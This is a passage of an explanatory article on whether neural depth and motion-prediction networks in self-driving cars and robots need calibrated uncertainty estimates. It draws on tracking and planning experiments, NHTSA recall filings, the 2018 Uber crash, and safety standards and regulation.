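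Errors in the other direction cause unnecessary braking, which has its own dangers. Half of the ambiguous pixels show the wall, and placing them at 50 metres creates a false obstacle 20 metres in front of it. In April 2024, a test vehicle from the robotaxi developer Zoox braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist in the next lane, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* covers unexpected braking with other road users following closely. Cruise reduced this braking by changing perception, prediction and planning. Neither company attributes the braking to a depth error, but both cases show why engineers can't treat every doubtful point as an obstacle.

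A robot arm can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the front of an 8-centimetre mug is 60 centimetres from the camera and the back of the shelf is at 80. If the network averages the two depths at an edge pixel, it places the pixel at 70 centimetres, which is 2 centimetres behind the mug, and a gripper that reaches for that point may knock the mug over. A stated error of 10 centimetres would give the robot a reason to look again from the side, but a stated error of 5 millimetres would not. A failed grasp usually does little harm, though, because touch sensors can detect an empty gripper and the robot can try again.

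### Fallbacks that depend on the stated uncertainty

Many systems slow down, stop or call for a human when they detect that perception has become unreliable. An overconfident estimate can prevent this. Suppose a car slows whenever the stated error exceeds 5 metres. If the actual error is about 20 metres, an accurate estimate triggers the slowdown, but an overconfident estimate of 0.5 metres doesn't.

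NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating a failure of this general kind in Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving. It suspects that the software doesn't always detect when poor visibility has degraded its cameras, or warn the driver appropriately. The agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, when it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Transport Topics says could lead to a recall. It asked Tesla for more data on July 2 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). This evidence doesn't show that the system computes a numerical uncertainty, or that any such number was too small.

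A fallback can also use evidence other than the network's uncertainty estimate. Sudhakar and colleagues compare a robot's depth predictions for the same place from successive viewpoints, since correct predictions should agree as the camera moves. This needs only one run of the network per image and works at 30 images per second on a small processor. Combined with a learned variance, the method had a calibration error 24 to 28% lower than an ensemble's. But it assumes a static scene, so a walking pedestrian can make correct predictions disagree, and it can miss an error at an edge if the network predicts the same wrong depth from every viewpoint.

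*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a monitor to trained planners to estimate the risk of each planned path. In closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next, braking when the estimated risk was high reduced collisions. That test covered only one of four planners, and most of its scenarios were designed to end in a collision, so it doesn't measure how often the monitor would cause unnecessary braking in ordinary driving. The monitor was worse at predicting collisions with objects that the planner's perception had missed.

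### Does better calibration improve tracking?

In *CalibTrack*, Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian (2026) tested the effect of overconfident estimates by keeping the detections identical for every method and changing only the stated uncertainty. Their system tracks pedestrians seen by several fixed cameras. Each detection has a position on the ground and a two-dimensional covariance, which affects which detections the system groups as one person, how much weight each camera gets and how far the filter moves its estimate.

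The experiment compared four ways of setting the covariance. The first is a hand-written rule from an earlier system, ModTrack, that increases uncertainty with distance. The second divides a base covariance by the detector's confidence. The third multiplies the hand-written rule's covariance by a single constant. The fourth is CalibTrack, a small network trained on negative log-likelihood plus two terms that reward correct average size and coverage.

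The table shows results for one type of tracker on WildTrack, a set of outdoor recordings from seven cameras. IDF1 measures how consistently the tracker follows each person (higher is better). The error ratio is the typical size of the actual errors divided by the predicted size, so values above 1 mean overconfidence. The adverse conditions include artificial weather, image noise and discolouration.

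| Covariance | IDF1, clean | Error ratio, clean | IDF1, adverse | Error ratio, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 95.5 | 0.67 | 75.8 | 0.93 |
| Scaled by confidence | 84.4 | 1.21 | 75.4 | 1.65 |
| Rule times one constant | 91.2 | 2.00 | 73.2 | 2.77 |
| CalibTrack | 89.6 | 1.06 | 77.6 | 1.26 |

The third row is close to a direct test of overconfidence. Roberts and colleagues meant the constant as a recalibration, but they computed it from a trimmed average that leaves out extreme errors. The result, 0.11, shrinks the stated errors to about a third of their original size and half the size of the actual errors. With nothing else changed, IDF1 on clean images fell by 4.3 points with this tracker and by 4.2 and 10.0 points with two others. On MultiviewX, a synthetic dataset with more crowded scenes, the same change lowered IDF1 by 3.9 points with the first tracker but raised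 it by about 1 point with each of the other two.

Better calibration did not always mean better tracking. On clean WildTrack images, CalibTrack's predicted errors were almost exactly right, but the hand-written rule scored 6 points higher on tracking, even though its predicted errors were 50% too large. CalibTrack scored higher only in adverse conditions. Training CalibTrack on NLL alone gave better average calibration in adverse conditions, but adding the other two loss terms gave better tracking.

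The 6-point lead on clean images may be partly luck, because the test covers only 40 images, or 20 seconds of recording. When Roberts and colleagues repeated the comparison on five longer stretches and averaged over all three trackers, the rule's lead in overall tracking accuracy shrank to 0.4 points, less than the variation between stretches. CalibTrack kept its advantage in adverse conditions, with a lead of 2.6 points of IDF1. That result doesn't show how the system would perform in unfamiliar weather, because the detectors had trained on images with the same artificial conditions.

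### Does it improve planning?

A planner can use uncertainty to decide how much room to leave. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) built a planner for self-driving cars that draws an ellipse around each predicted position of another vehicle. The ellipse contains the vehicle's centre with a chosen probability. The planner enlarges it to account for the size of both cars, then stays outside it. At 95%, the ellipse extends 2.45 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 2 metres requires 4.9 metres of extra room, and one of 0.5 metres requires 1.2 metres.

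Shah and colleagues paired this planner with two forecasting networks and ran it in nuPlan, a driving simulator in which other vehicles react. The networks share most of their design, but one, HAICU, can also use the detector's uncertainty about an object's type. With 8-second forecasts, the planner had an overall driving score of 0.79 using HAICU and 0.55 using the other network, Trajectron++. With HAICU, it also made more progress along the route and kept a longer time to collision, 2.5 seconds compared with 1.2. HAICU's predicted positions were less accurate, with an average error for the best of five samples of 5.7 metres compared with 4.7, but its NLL was better, 1.95 compared with 3.29.

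Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the distribution matters more to this planner than the accuracy of the predicted positions. But their own figures leave it uncertain whether calibration explains the result. The two networks had the same calibration error on nuPlan, 0.13, and the simulator doesn't supply the class probabilities that HAICU was designed to use. A crude baseline that assumed constant speed and a tiny fixed variance scored 0.72, well above Trajectron++, despite an NLL of 1,720.

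Their second experiment is more direct, because they multiplied HAICU's covariances by a constant and left everything else alone.

| Covariance multiplied by | Overall score | Progress along the route | Time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 2.27 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 3.19 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 2.04 |

Smaller covariances let the car make more progress but left it less time to spare. The best overall score, 0.77, came at a third of the original covariance, so Shah and colleagues infer that HAICU was underconfident. The original covariance scored 0.73, which is within the margin of error, but the drop to 0.64 at five times the covariance supports their inference. With Trajectron++, no rescaling raised the score above 0.58. Rescaling can't help much if the ellipses are in the wrong places, and in one example Trajectron++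 failed to predict another car's right turn.

The planner also treats all predicted modes alike when it avoids collisions. It stays out of the ellipse for a turn with a probability of 0.01 just as it does for a turn with a probability of 0.3. It therefore needs the right modes and widths, but its safety margin hardly depends on the modes' relative probabilities.

Other planners limit the total probability of a collision. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) reports that in several studies of such planners, collisions were much rarer than the stated limit, so the robots were more cautious than necessary. Too much uncertainty can make a robot freeze because every path looks dangerous.

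Increasing the variance can also lower the computed probability of a collision, an effect known as probability dilution. Suppose a pedestrian's estimated position is in the middle of a car's 2-metre-wide path. If the standard deviation of the sideways position is 0.5 metres, the probability that the pedestrian is in the path is 95%. At 5 metres it is 16%, and at 20 metres only 4%. A planner with a limit of 5% would drive on in the last case, where the pedestrian's position is least certain. Inflating every variance is therefore not a safe default for this kind of planner.

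### Crashes in official filings

US companies must file a report with NHTSA when they find a safety defect. For a robotaxi fleet, the resulting "recall" is usually a software update that the company has already installed. Several of these filings describe wrong predictions of how another vehicle would move, which the system makes after it estimates the vehicle's depth.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) comes close to describing overconfidence. On April 8, 2025, an empty robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. At speeds above 40 mph, when another vehicle crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the lane. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction and then had too little time to react. A creeping car may stop or continue, so the distribution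 of its possible paths has two modes. The report establishes that the software predicted the wrong one, but it doesn't give the probabilities, so the true odds might have justified high confidence in most such cases. It also doesn't describe how Zoox trained the network.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 300 driving systems and one collision, with an articulated bus in San Francisco on March 23, 2023. The car initially detected both sections of the bus. As the bus pulled out, its rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and pull the rear along, so the car braked too late and hit the back of the bus. This is analogous to the Kalman filter that rejects a correct reading, because the prediction about the hidden section outweighed the visible slowing of the rear one. It is only an analogy,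 since Cruise doesn't describe how the software weighed the two.

In Phoenix on December 11, 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, partly in the next lane. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted the towed vehicle's motion, but the field for the cause contains only "NR" (not reported). The second collision suggests a systematic error, which another car with the same software would probably repeat.

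These filings establish that wrong motion predictions contributed to crashes, but not that a training loss caused them. Training data that lacked a type of vehicle, a hand-written rule about trailers, or a planner that ignored the less likely mode could each produce the same crash.

The fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much can go wrong outside the network, because the system lost tracking history that better depth estimates would not have restored. An Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk, according to the US accident investigators' report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). The software then repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.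 IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each change started a new track, so the system lost her previous path and couldn't predict that she would cross in front of the car.

Accurate detection doesn't guarantee the right response. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that slowed down when they detected a flooded lane on a fast road, but might not stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

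These cases come from fleets that drive a great deal, and Waymo has found in its own analyses that its driverless cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. So a fleet can have a good overall record and still make systematic errors in unusual situations. That record doesn't show whether calibration matters, because crash rates measure the whole system's performance rather than the quality of its internal uncertainty estimates.

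### What standards and law require

None of the three relevant industry standards prescribes a loss function or a maximum calibration error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. In its terms, the overconfident estimate of 50 metres is a functional insufficiency, and a pedestrian's outline in front of a distant wall is a condition that triggers it. Developers have to look for such conditions, reduce the risk and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from conditions they haven't discovered.

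ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI components in road vehicles, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Under UL 4600, the developer of an autonomous product chooses the technology and prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. A safety case that relies on a fallback starting at a stated error of 5 metres needs evidence that stated errors of that size are accurate, while one that relies on lidar and an emergency brake needs evidence about those instead. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them.

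In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes mainly through investigations and recalls. A company has to report a defect that creates a safety risk, but as Waymo's filing shows, it can leave the technical cause blank. In the European Union, manufacturers must get approval before sale. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) requires a documented safety concept, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and tests of the vehicle. These requirements apply to the system as a whole, and a manufacturer can meet them without calibrated networks.

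The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but most of its high-risk duties don't apply directly to cars, which remain under vehicle approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, but their taking effect won't by itself force a carmaker to calibrate a depth network.

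### Is calibrated uncertainty necessary?

Bhatt and colleagues argue that the standard methods of robotics need a noise model for every sensor, so if a neural network replaces the sensor, the uncertainty it outputs has to serve as that model. Beemelmanns and colleagues add that cars may share detections with one another, and the receiving car then has only the numbers and can't check them against the original image.

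The opposing view is that safety is a property of the whole system. A car with cameras, radar and lidar doesn't depend on one pixel, and engineers can test its behaviour directly without checking whether each internal probability is right. Roberts and colleagues' results partly support this view. On clean WildTrack images, the best and worst covariances gave IDF1 scores 11 points apart. Going from seven cameras to two lowered CalibTrack's score by 58 points, though removing only one lowered it by 1.3. The success of the hand-written rule also suggests that stated errors may only need to be large enough. Bhatt and colleagues call such estimates consistent, a weaker requirement than calibration, but probability dilution shows that a larger stated error isn't always safer.

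Redundant sensors don't solve the problem if the system combines them by their stated variances. Suppose a radar correctly measures 30 metres with an accurate standard deviation of 1 metre, and the camera estimates 50 metres with a stated standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The camera gets four times the radar's weight, and the combined estimate is 46 metres. A rule that brakes for the nearest plausible reading would use the radar's 30 metres and wouldn't need either variance, but it would also brake more often for false obstacles, such as the points in front of the wall.

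Redundancy also works best when sensors fail for different reasons. If a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, independently, both miss once in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as heavy spray, both miss about once in 10,000. In Tempe, Uber had removed a backup by disabling the Volvo's own emergency braking system, because its radar could have interfered with the test sensors. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), about cars that might start moving beside a person lying on the ground, mentions a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, which helps only after a collision.

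How much calibration a system needs therefore depends on how it uses the uncertainty estimate. A filter that weights sensors by variance, a planner with a limit on collision probability and a fallback with a threshold in metres all need error estimates of about the right size. A tracker with fixed noise needs much less calibration, as does a planner that avoids every predicted mode regardless of its probability, provided that the modes include the true outcome. Even then, someone has to choose the fixed noise or the safety margin, and measured errors are the natural basis for that choice.

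System-level testing gives the most convincing evidence about common situations but the weakest about rare ones. US drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would average only three or four deaths over 300 million miles. That is too few to compare precisely with a driverless fleet that has driven the same distance, and new software can change the fleet's risk before it drives another 300 million. A coverage test on pedestrians' outlines needs no crashes. It can't show that a car is safe, but it can reveal before deployment that a stated uncertainty of 0.5 metres should be 20 metres.
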